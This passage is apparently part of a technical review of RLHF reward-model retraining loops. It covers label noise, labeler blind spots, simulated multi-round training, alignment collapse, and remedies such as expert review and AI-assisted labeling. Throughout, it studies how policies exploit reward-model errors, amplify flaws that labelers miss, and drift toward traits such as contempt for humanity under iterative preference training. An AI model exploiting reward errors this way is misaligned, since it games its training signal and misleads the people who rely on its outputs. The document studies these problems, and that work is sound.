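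Some biases that labelers share do little harm to the reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models on graded preferences, found that a systematic shift in how labelers used the scale hardly affected performance. Unlike a blind spot, such a shift doesn't favor any particular flaw.

Random label errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, as expected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion needed 33% reversed for the same drop. Accuracy changed much less, and the smaller model still predicted more than 61% of test comparisons correctly with 30% of the labels reversed. It became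 less confident in its correct predictions but did not make more confident mistakes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that reversing 30% of labels changed the reward model's confidence but had little effect on its accuracy.

At 50%, the labels contain no information. Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses and used the model trained on clean labels to judge the picks. The model trained on fully random labels picked no better than chance, although the scores it gave its picks rose steadily with the number of candidates. Random label errors thus waste optimization, but an error that labelers share directs it toward responses with the flaw they miss.

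Random errors can still do harm when data are limited. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as simulated labelers. Overoptimization did not appear with a single, consistent GPT-4 labeler. It did appear with 13 varied simulated labelers and a random quarter of the labels reversed, much as it did with human labels. It also seemed to occur with random reversals alone.

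People compared the resulting policies' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on the noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the model it started from (44%), while the policy trained with the consistent labeler won 50%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels make the reward model less accurate, which leaves more errors for optimization to exploit. Fresh labels work well against such errors because the errors average out.

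### Small batches and shared features

When labelers share an error, a surplus of flawed responses can also do harm if data are limited. Developers may add a penalty that keeps scores close to zero unless the data support a larger gap, as in the standard fit that Procaccia and colleagues analyze. With few pairs that mix a flawed response with a sound one, the penalty keeps the hidden flaw's bonus small. A surplus of flawed responses can add more of these pairs, which lets the bonus grow.

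This example adds a penalty of 10 times the squared bonus to the total loss over 1,000 pairs, and counts only comparisons between a response with a hidden flaw and a sound one. The bonus is 0.43 with the reference policy's 90 comparisons, 0.59 with the first optimized policy's 214 and 0.71 with the second's 497. At a β of 0.282, the next policy would multiply the flaw's relative weight by about 4.5 with the reference policy's comparisons and about 13 with the second optimized policy's.

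In this setting, the argument against fresh sampling is correct. Labels on the reference policy's responses contain the same error, but they provide too little evidence for the reward model to learn it fully. That shortage of evidence also weakens the penalty for flaws labelers can see, and the protection it gives fades as the dataset grows. The protection probably matters most for narrow topics or unusual flaws, where even a large dataset has few relevant comparisons.

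A reward model too simple to tell the hidden flaw from the visible one has a different problem. Suppose it has a single score for "sounds confident", which applies to responses with either flaw. In the reference policy's batch, the two flaws are equally common, and labelers' preference for the hidden flaw cancels their dislike of the visible one, so the score is zero. The second optimized policy's batch has 497 comparisons between a hidden flaw and an unflawed response, but only one between a visible flaw and an unflawed response. The reward model now gives both flaws a bonus of 0.84, and the next policy will bring back the visible flaw that the last refresh round had removed.

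Pooling the comparisons from all three batches would cut the shared bonus to 0.36, because the older data contain more cases where the response with the visible flaw lost. A larger reward model that could tell the two flaws apart would not have the problem.

Wu's experiments suggest that errors on one kind of comparison can affect others. Wu trained the smaller reward model with 30% of its labels reversed, all on the closest pairs. It disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 40% of test comparisons, compared with about 20% when the reversed labels were chosen at random and 23% when they were on the clearest pairs. The 40% exceeds the share of labels reversed, which is consistent with errors spreading, though close calls also flip easily when a model is retrained. Wu chose the pairs by score gap, so the result doesn't show how a blind spot for a particular flaw would spread.

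Random reversals also increased the reward model's reliance on length, even though the reversals were unrelated to length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

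## What simulated retraining loops show

A single refit cannot show whether errors build up, because each new reward model changes the policy that generates the next batch. To study several rounds, researchers replace human labelers with a formula or another model, which lets them run many rounds cheaply and check each policy against the source of the labels. Most of these simulations treat that source as correct by definition, so they test how a reward model's own errors develop but leave out the errors that labelers share.

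### Four rounds with a labeler that is never wrong

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and measured true quality by the large model's scores on 2,000 unseen prompts.

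The experiments used a KL penalty β of 0.0001, which hardly restrains the policy. At a KL divergence of 200, the penalty takes only 0.02 points off the average score. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond that distance and turned negative. When the policy restarted from its original version each round, the fourth-round gold score stayed positive at the same distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had learned from. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, though gains flattened after the third. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design.

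The researchers tried three ways of handling comparisons from earlier rounds. Keeping all of them worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of that advantage probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round this reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Of the two smaller datasets, a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round's comparisons alone.

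The version that used only the latest comparisons is close to a fair test of fresh sampling. Its first reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and each later one on 1,000 comparisons between responses from an optimized policy. The later reward models were much more robust to optimization. This suggests that, when labels are correct, a comparison from the optimized policy is more useful than one from the reference policy. However, this version had only four seeds, and developers must complete the earlier rounds before they have an optimized policy to sample from.

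Correcting the reward model did not always fix the policy. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had lost much of their variety, so a better reward model had few alternatives to reward. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies improved results steadily on average, but badly overoptimized runs still failed to recover.

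Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than smaller ones. The improvement was largest when the policy trained against reward models from several rounds at once, using either their average score or their lowest. With the larger models, these methods did almost as well as pooling all the data.

Wolf and colleagues also define when such a loop has settled. They call a reward model *performatively stable* if optimizing a policy against it, sampling from that policy and refitting gives the same reward model. They note that repeated rounds may never reach this state, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

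Stability does not guarantee quality when labelers have a blind spot. In the worked example, the second reward model is stable, since a third round under the same conditions changes nothing, yet 53% of the policy's responses have the hidden flaw. Wolf's experiment could not produce this outcome, because if the 7-billion-parameter model has a blind spot, the resulting flaw counts as quality in the gold score.

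### How a policy's samples shift the next reward model

The loop can fail to reach a good policy even when the labels are correct. Gauthier and colleagues traced one kind of failure to ordinary training not accounting for how a change in the policy's responses also changes the reward model fitted to them.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that responses differ only in their amount of detail, y, and that their true quality is

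U(y) = 4y − y²

Quality rises to 4 at y = 2 and falls back to zero at y = 4. The reward model can't represent a peak, because it scores every response as w × y, with a single adjustable weight w. In each round, developers learn the exact quality of the policy's current responses and refit the weight, which gives

w = U(y) / y = 4 − y

The refitted reward model scores the current responses perfectly, since w × y equals U(y). But the policy trains on the slope of the score with respect to y, which is w, and w is positive for any y below 4. At the best amount of detail, y = 2, the slope is still 2, so training adds more detail.

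Suppose also that the policy moves a small step each round and a penalty of 0.1 × y² stands in for the KL penalty. The loop then settles at y = 3.33, where the quality is 2.22 instead of 4. Nobody has mislabeled anything, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

Now count the effect of the refit as well. Raising y by a small amount lowers the next weight by the same amount, so the score after refitting changes at the rate

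w + y × (dw/dy) = (4 − y) − y = 4 − 2y

Ordinary training uses the first part, 4 − y. The second part, −y, is the *parameter-steering term*. Their sum is the slope of true quality, which is zero at y = 2. With the same penalty, a policy trained on this sum would stop at y = 1.82, where quality is 3.97.

Gauthier and colleagues derive the general version in the same way:

1. For policy parameters θ, refitting produces the reward-model parameters φ*(θ) that minimize the loss L on the policy's own responses.
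2. After the refit, the policy's objective is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where J is the average score minus the KL penalty.
3. By the chain rule, dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ). The first term is the ordinary policy gradient and the second is the steering term.
4. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to φ is zero. It must stay zero as θ changes, so dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

The last step requires the reward model's loss to have a single, well-defined minimum. Neural network losses generally lack one. In the researchers' simulation, the condition failed at all 81 points where they checked it, but a simpler approximation to the steering term still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula.

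The derivation assumes that the labels measure true quality. If they measure only labelers' approval, a policy that anticipates the refit would maximize that approval instead.

### Collapse without labeler error

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for when ordinary training fails to reach the better outcome. The policy exploits the reward model's errors and settles on poor responses that score well.

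The main simulation replaces text with lists of ten numbers. The true utility has a single sharp peak with a value of 10, and the reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and produced five new samples. The reward model trained on the exact utilities of the 50 most recent samples, or ten rounds' worth. The policy first moved toward the peak, then drifted away.

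Two changes largely removed the problem. Ordinary training came much closer to the peak when the reward model had 256 units in each layer. Keeping every sample from all rounds had a similar effect, even with the small network. Enlarging the buffer from one sample to 500 did not reliably help. Recent samples all come from the area where the policy currently is, so a reward model trained only on them can become inaccurate about how quality changes elsewhere.

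Using larger reward models and keeping all past data helped in both this simulation and Wolf's. But both simulations used correct labels, so keeping old data carried no risk of preserving labelers' past errors.

According to the paper's abstract, feedback on the exploited responses reinforces the reward model's errors. An appendix gives a milder account, in which retraining may correct an error, but only after the policy has moved on to responses that the reward model has not yet learned to score. Smaller policy updates between batches might help if the corrections are only late, but would be little use if the labels themselves reinforced the error.

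Collapse occurs in this simulation even though the labels are the true utility, so it doesn't require labeler error. Because the labels contain no errors, the simulation can't test whether labeler errors cause collapse or make it worse.

### The proposed correction

To put the steering term back into training, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization*, which adjusts the score of each response before the policy trains on it. In its simplified form, the adjusted score is

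score − γ × s × (score − true quality)

where s measures how strongly a training step on the response changes the response's own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated responses lose points and underrated ones gain them. When γ × s equals 1, the adjusted score is simply the true quality. In the ten-number simulation, this correction brought the policy close to the peak.

Developers use a reward model because they don't know the true quality, so the researchers also propose a version of the correction that estimates the error. It compares a response's scores before and after the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the correction lowers the score further.

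This version can detect only errors that the labels contradict. In the worked example, it would penalize the visible flaw, which the refresh round removes anyway, but not the hidden one.

The researchers tested both versions on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest raw or corrected score, depending on the version. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The frozen copy also labeled the comparison, choosing the response to which it assigned the higher per-word probability.

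After the policies were trained, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Correction compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeler's verdict on every candidate | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

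Some of the first correction's lead may come from extra information rather than foresight, because it consults the labeler about all eight candidates, while ordinary training gets a label only for the chosen one. The second correction works with the same labels as ordinary training, and its result is much weaker. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

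Each policy came from a single training run. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits what the model can learn and makes collapse more likely. They compared the finished policies only with one another, not with the original model, so the test doesn't show that ordinary training made the policy worse. The labels were also based on how probable a response was, whereas the final judgments were based on truthfulness. A policy could have won simply because it stayed closer to the original model.

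### Other ways a loop can amplify a bias

Labelers can reinforce a bias without approving of it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that preference training amplifies a bias when the responses that contain it also tend to be better in other respects. A comparison records which response the labeler preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to reward the bias itself. This differs from a blind spot because the labelers can judge every pair correctly. More accurate judgments would therefore not remove the bias, but comparing biased and unbiased responses of equal quality would.

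Hahm and colleagues also ran five refresh rounds with a language model as the labeler and kept all the old comparisons. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then nearly every new pair had the bias in both responses, so fresh comparisons mainly diluted the older data. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

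Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest simulation to a loop with systematically biased labels in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then ran repeated cycles of DPO, sampling new comparisons for each cycle. A fixed rule labeled the latest model's responses as better than the original model's, regardless of content. This imitates users who always like the newest version better.

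Traits often grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception among the restarted runs used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. In the runs that continued from the previous model, the KL penalty was also measured against that model, as in the version of the worked example where the hidden flaw kept spreading.

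Two features of this setup probably favor the trait's growth. The rule always picks the newer model's response, whereas labelers with a blind spot still judge everything else about a response correctly. The rejected responses come from the original model, which rarely shows the trait, so mixed pairs remain common even as the trait becomes dominant. Roe and colleagues used no separate reward model and ran no version with correct labels, so they can't tell how much of the growth came from the biased rule.

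The same study suggests that training on a model's own text is not enough to amplify a trait. When the researchers trained each new model on documents written by the previous one, without using preferences, only 12 of 270 runs met their threshold for amplification.

Chen and colleagues proved that training can also fail when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, even if labelers' preferences are fixed and known exactly. With large updates and mostly on-policy samples, the policy may collapse onto a few responses when preferences follow a clear ranking. This turns a mild preference into a near certainty, whether or not the preference is sound. If preferences instead run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy may swing back and forth forever. Other settings guarantee that it converges.

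Rising benchmark scores can hide a gradual drift in the features a model favors. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), four rounds of iterative DPO raised a model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7.6% to 13.1%, while the kinds of features it favored moved away from those in the initial preference data. A method designed to hold those features steady reached 15.2%. The gains therefore didn't depend on the drift, though the comparison doesn't show whether the drift was toward worse responses.

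### Models that reward themselves

A loop in which a model judges its own answers is analogous to one with biased labelers. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied models that answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. If five of eight answers give the same wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in some other way, the model rewards the five but not the two. Seven of the eight rewards are then wrong, and training makes the mistaken answer even more common. The more confident the model is in a mistake, the more of its rewards are wrong.

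In an arithmetic task, Tan and colleagues varied each kind of reward error separately. With total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own answers strengthened correct updates when the majority was right and harmful updates when it was wrong. Drawing the rewards from several different models reduced this problem, and the resulting policy came within 3.6% of one trained on verified answers.

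The analogy is limited because a self-rewarding model's judgment changes along with its answers, whereas human labelers don't pick up the policy's latest mistakes just because it makes them. The self-rewarding system also has no human labelers and no reward model for developers to refit. Its questions have answers that anyone can check, so an outside source can expose the errors. Fresh human labels are more independent of the policy than self-generated rewards, which is a reason to refresh them, but that independence doesn't help with a flaw that people already miss.

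### The missing experiment

The next table sets out who supplied the labels in each loop and what happened to the older data.

| Simulation | Source of the labels | Older data | Result over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Large reward model, treated as correct | All, a sample or none | Overoptimization fell |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ten numbers | True utility | Recent samples or all | Collapse with a small reward model and recent samples only |
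| Gauthier and colleagues, Llama | Frozen language model, treated as correct | None | Not measured |
| Hahm and colleagues | Language model judging quality | All | Bias grew, then weakened |
| Roe and colleagues | Rule that favors the newest model | None | Traits grew mainly when weights carried over |

None of these simulations gives labelers a specific blind spot and then compares sampling policies. An experiment that did so would need to pair each of two sampling policies, the reference policy and an optimized one, with both gold labels and systematically biased labels. All four conditions would use the same number of comparisons, and a judge without the bias would evaluate the resulting policies.

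| Source of the responses | Gold labels | Systematically biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Run, in the first round of Wolf and colleagues | Partly covered, by the theory and selection tests of Shapira and colleagues |
| Optimized policy | Run, in the later rounds of Wolf and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues | Not run in full, with Roe and colleagues the nearest case |

Wen and colleagues' study also belongs near the upper right cell, but it stopped after one round. No published experiment appears to have run all four conditions together. That conclusion is provisional because new work on iterated training appears every few months, and companies may be doing some of it internally.

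The worked example shows why one column of results is not enough. The source of the responses makes no difference if comparisons are unlimited and the reward model fits them exactly. In that case, after the next optimization, 99% of responses would be sound with gold labels and 47% with labels that have the blind spot. The source does matter when data are limited. The following figures use 1,000 pairs and the penalty on large score gaps from the small-batch calculation. They count only comparisons between a flawed response and a sound one, and the next optimization starts from the original reference policy.

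| Source of the responses | Sound responses with gold labels | Sound responses with biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 97.6% | 79% |
| First optimized policy | 98.7% | 68% |

Sampling from the optimized policy adds one percentage point when the labels are correct and subtracts 11 when they are not. A researcher who tested only with gold labels would therefore choose the sampling method that does more harm when labelers have a blind spot.

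The difference in the right-hand column could also be reversed, because sampling from the optimized policy can shrink the hidden flaw's bonus when labelers disagree about the flaw. An experiment would have to measure which effect is larger for real reward models and repeat the comparison with old data kept and with old data discarded, since in the simulations this choice could determine whether a loop recovered.

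## How to sample and label so that shared errors are caught

Developers can change which responses labelers see, or who judges the responses and with what help. Choosing different responses changes how often labelers see a flaw, but not how they judge it.

### Mixing and pairing responses

Supporters of fresh sampling would take both responses in a pair from the current policy, while critics prefer the reference policy or an early snapshot. Some designs combine the two approaches. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) draws responses from the model and from an existing dataset with equal probability, which improved training for the same amount of data.

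*AIR* (2025) compared ways of building preference pairs from a Llama-based model's own responses and those of outside models, with four pairs per instruction in each case. The best design paired one of the model's own responses with each of four outside responses. It scored 1.38 points higher on benchmarks than using only outside responses and 2.56 points higher than using only the model's own.

Pairing responses from different sources also keeps mixed pairs common when a hidden flaw has spread. A mixed pair has one response with the flaw and one sound response. The table shows how many there are per 1,000 pairs in the worked example.

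| Current policy | Share with the hidden flaw | Both responses from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the original reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First optimized | 34.5% | 214 | 326 |
| Second optimized | 53% | 497 | 497 |
| Second optimized, with a moving reference | 95% | 82 | 861 |

When 95% of responses have the flaw, pairing them with reference responses instead of with each other yields ten times as many comparisons in which only one response has it. This helps only if labelers usually prefer the response without the flaw. Ordinary labelers, who prefer the flawed response 70% of the time, would get 603 of 861 such comparisons wrong. Experts who prefer it only 20% of the time would get 172 wrong.

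Such pairs also make the flaw hard to separate from the other effects of training. If nearly all current responses have the flaw and few reference responses do, a reward model may learn to reward the flaw because it appears alongside an unrelated improvement, such as clearer writing, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

Keeping all earlier comparisons worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but it leaves the labelers' errors in the data. The sampler that Kim, Yun and colleagues compute before training avoids selecting for the reward model's errors, but the same people still label the pairs it produces.

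### Reweighting old comparisons

Fresh labels cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of their benefit from old ones. They keep the original comparisons and weight each one by how much more often the current policy would produce that pair:

weight = [π_new(A|x) × π_new(B|x)] / [π_old(A|x) × π_old(B|x)]

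Here A and B are the two responses, π_old is the policy that wrote them and π_new is the current policy. The average weighted loss then equals the average loss on comparisons from the current policy, so training fits the reward model mainly to the responses that the current policy tends to write.

In the full formula, the probability that labelers prefer A to B appears in both the numerator and the denominator, because the same people would judge the pair whichever policy wrote it. It therefore cancels, and the labelers' errors stay in the data. In the worked example, the first optimization made the hidden flaw 6.9 times as common and sound responses 0.345 times as common. Each of the 90 comparisons between a flawed and a sound response in the reference batch therefore gets a weight of 2.38 (6.9 × 0.345). Together they count as 214 comparisons, the same number that fresh sampling would have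 produced, but the flawed response still wins 70% of them. The estimate is also still about as imprecise as one based on 90 labels.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarization, using a large reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. After ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. This rose to 71.4% when they paused training once to refit the reward model with new weights, and to 73.6% with two refits. On a chatbot task, the same model gained only 3 to 4 points.

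The weights may not explain most of this gain. The method also measures the KL penalty against the previous policy instead of the original one, and in a single-run comparison that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the method raises the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become 22,000 times as likely would count at most 1% more than one whose probability hadn't changed. The remaining 4 points could therefore come as much from refitting or chance as from the weights. Measuring the penalty against the previous policy is also what let the hidden flaw spread to 95% of responses in the worked example.

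### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Developers can also save money by labeling only the comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain. This finds comparisons the reward model hasn't learned to predict, but it can miss flaws that labelers overlook, since the reward model may predict the labelers' mistaken preference with high confidence.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested this kind of selection on simulated control tasks. With labels from a program, its method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With crowdsourced labels, no method did better by selecting comparisons than by picking them at random, possibly because the crowd's preferences varied in ways that the methods couldn't represent.

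Hard comparisons are also more likely to be mislabeled. *RLTHF* (2025), which directs human effort to the samples that are hardest to label, warns that wrong labels in existing datasets are mixed in with these samples and can carry over into later iterations. For their experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that contradicted the model. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another, and policies trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

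Reversing labels that contradict the reward model's scores corrects random mistakes, but it would make the labels favor a hidden flaw even more. In the worked example, the reward model scores the flawed response higher, so the reversed labels would be the 30% that correctly favor the sound response. The flawed response would then win every comparison.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population of labelers. Selecting different pairs doesn't change that population, so developers can't rely on it to remove an error that most labelers share.

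### How much weight experts need

Slower expert review of a random share of comparisons changes the population that the reward model learns from. Suppose experts prefer the hidden flaw to a sound response 20% of the time and their labels carry a share w of the total weight. The pooled preference for the flawed response is then

0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w = 0.7 − 0.5w

It falls below one half only when w exceeds 40%. If experts review 5% of the pairs and ordinary labelers judge the rest, each expert label must count k times as much as an ordinary one, where

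0.05k / (0.05k + 0.95) = 0.4

This gives k ≈ 12.7. The next table shows what happens at other weights if the reward model fits the pooled labels exactly and developers optimize again from the original reference policy with β = 0.282.

| Weight of each expert label | Experts' share of the weight | Pooled preference for the flaw | Score bonus | Responses with the hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
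| No experts | 0% | 70% | +0.85 | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 67.5% | +0.73 | 43% |
| 5 | 21% | 60% | +0.39 | 18% |
| 12.7 | 40% | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | −0.34 | 2% |

Most of the benefit comes before the preference reverses. At a weight of 5, the reward model still gives the flaw a bonus, but the flaw's share has dropped by two thirds. At a weight of 12.7, the bonus is gone and the flaw is about as common as it was before training.

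These are averages, and a real batch contains few expert labels on any one flaw. Experts would label about 11 of the 214 relevant comparisons from the first optimized policy. At a weight of 12.7, an error of one standard deviation in the bonus would double or halve the flaw's relative weight in the next policy. Heavy weights also make the other scores noisier. If 50 of the 1,000 comparisons in a batch count 12.7 times each, the batch is about as precise as 279 equally weighted comparisons.

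Developers can avoid heavy weights by first using the experts to find the flaw. When experts rejudge pairs that ordinary labelers have already compared, they disagree with the earlier label on 62% of pairs in which one response has the hidden flaw and the other is sound. Two ordinary labelers disagree with each other on 42% of these pairs. Someone who reads the disputed pairs may notice what they have in common, and developers can then have experts relabel only the comparisons that involve this flaw.

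Experts who partly share the blind spot are far less useful. If they prefer the flaw 45% of the time instead of 20%, they need 80% of the weight, and each of their labels must count 76 times as much as an ordinary one. If they prefer it 60% of the time, no weight is enough. Training doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, since the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study often approved wrong programs.

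### What expert review costs

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, paid its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 5% of 100,000 comparisons would cost about $208,000 at ten minutes each, or $1.25 million at an hour each. The project also had trouble getting its experts to agree. It improved agreement by telling them to focus on major errors and omissions, which could lead reviewers to overlook subtle flaws.

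Another way to limit the cost is to send experts only the disputed cases. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI agents that operate computers, three graduate students labeled every item independently and explained their verdicts in writing. Experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The whole effort took about 800 hours.

In the worked example, this arrangement would do surprisingly well. Three independent labelers would all choose the flawed response 34% of the time (0.7³) and disagree 63% of the time. If experts settled the disagreements and chose the flawed response 20% of the time, the flawed response would win 47% of comparisons overall, and the reward model would score it slightly below a sound response.

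The result depends on labelers making their mistakes on different pairs. If every labeler is wrong on the same 70% of pairs, nobody disagrees, so no expert sees the mistakes and the flawed response still wins 70% of the time. If the blind spot is stronger and each labeler independently prefers the flawed response 90% of the time, that response would win 78% of the time even after expert review. Reviewing a random share of pairs finds fewer disputes per pair reviewed, but it also covers pairs on which everyone agrees.

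### AI assistance for labelers

The second group of judges needn't be better than ordinary labelers overall, as long as it has different weaknesses. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker that could search the web. The fact-checker and human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

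The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people only these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed raters the AI's search results and quotations from sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When raters saw the reasoning and verdict as well, they did better where the AI was right and worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. With a majority vote and quoted evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

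Practice may explain part of that last gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practiced raters without assistance brought combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Raters with the quotations were also slower, completing about 15 sentences an hour compared with 25 for unassisted raters in the first experiment, though they were checking harder sentences.

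A second trial found less to gain from combining human and AI judgments. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people on nine sets of questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. On the questions for which they combined judgments, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence added only 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those items.

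Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. An assistant with the same blind spot as the labelers would therefore probably not help them notice it.

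Breaking a question into smaller ones helped with some tasks. It raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used, but didn't raise it on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the smaller questions were about a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. These results come from only 122 test questions across all the tasks.

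*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) says that unless developers pay for experts, the only practical way to check comparisons with objective answers is to use language models with tools. More than 90% of these comparisons involved mathematics, code, specialized knowledge or looking up information. Many other preferences have no objective answer, and the paper reports that differences in tone, expectations and personal bias remained even with detailed labeling instructions.

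### Judging after the consequences

Waiting for a response's consequences before labeling it can expose a flaw that neither ordinary labelers nor experts notice in the text. Suppose labelers choose the flawed response only 5% of the time when the outcome reveals the flaw. Outcomes would then need to reveal it in 31% of comparisons to bring the overall preference for the flawed response below one half.

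Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the user's decision and its result before the evaluator rates the advice. The conversation can influence what the user buys, but the simulator gets the product's features from a fixed record, so a chatbot that falsely promises an 8K screen can't make the simulated television have one. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because the chatbot's wording doesn't influence the simulator's errors.

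Users' outcomes in restaurant recommendations and course advising, as in shopping, got worse with immediate ratings and better with delayed ones. A language model labeled all 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

The method can't expose a consequence that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator predicts whether a customer likes a laptop but not whether the battery fails after a year, advice that hides the battery problem will still look good. Real outcomes would include the failure, but they arrive late, and for many responses nobody records them.

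### Auditing the labelers

Developers can test labelers by adding comparisons with known answers to their work. If labelers chose the flawed response in 35 of 50 such comparisons, that would be about three standard errors above an even split, which is strong evidence of a blind spot. But someone has to know about a flaw to write a test for it. Ordinary attention checks don't catch the unknown flaws, because an attentive labeler can still be fooled.

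Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a standard check on reward models has the same gap. Developers usually test whether a reward model predicts labels it wasn't trained on. If those labels come from the same people who labeled the training data, a reward model that has learned their shared bias will score as more accurate.

One proposed audit checks whether strained labelers come to prefer immediate emotional validation. Company records could show whether a labeler's choices change over a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many labelers' choices change together when the instructions change. The main prediction is that labelers' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content. Only someone with access to such records can test this.

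Outsiders can run a more limited version on a model's responses to 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses to each prompt. Software then measures features such as how early a response validates the user and how much of it redirects them to help. If the hypothesis is right, validation should be strongest on the prompts about distress instead of rising everywhere.

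Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot with three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, but have not reported results. Because GPT-4o supplied some of the preference ratings used to train Tulu 3, the pilot can show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained human labelers caused the pattern. A search for changes over time would also miss a blind spot that labelers have from their first day.

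### Counterfactual pairs

Once developers suspect a particular flaw, they can construct comparisons that isolate it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model seems to favor. The paper tested each description by adding the feature to one response, removing it from another and checking whether the scores changed as expected. Using 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including ones for padding, prestigious-sounding language and overly decisive wording.

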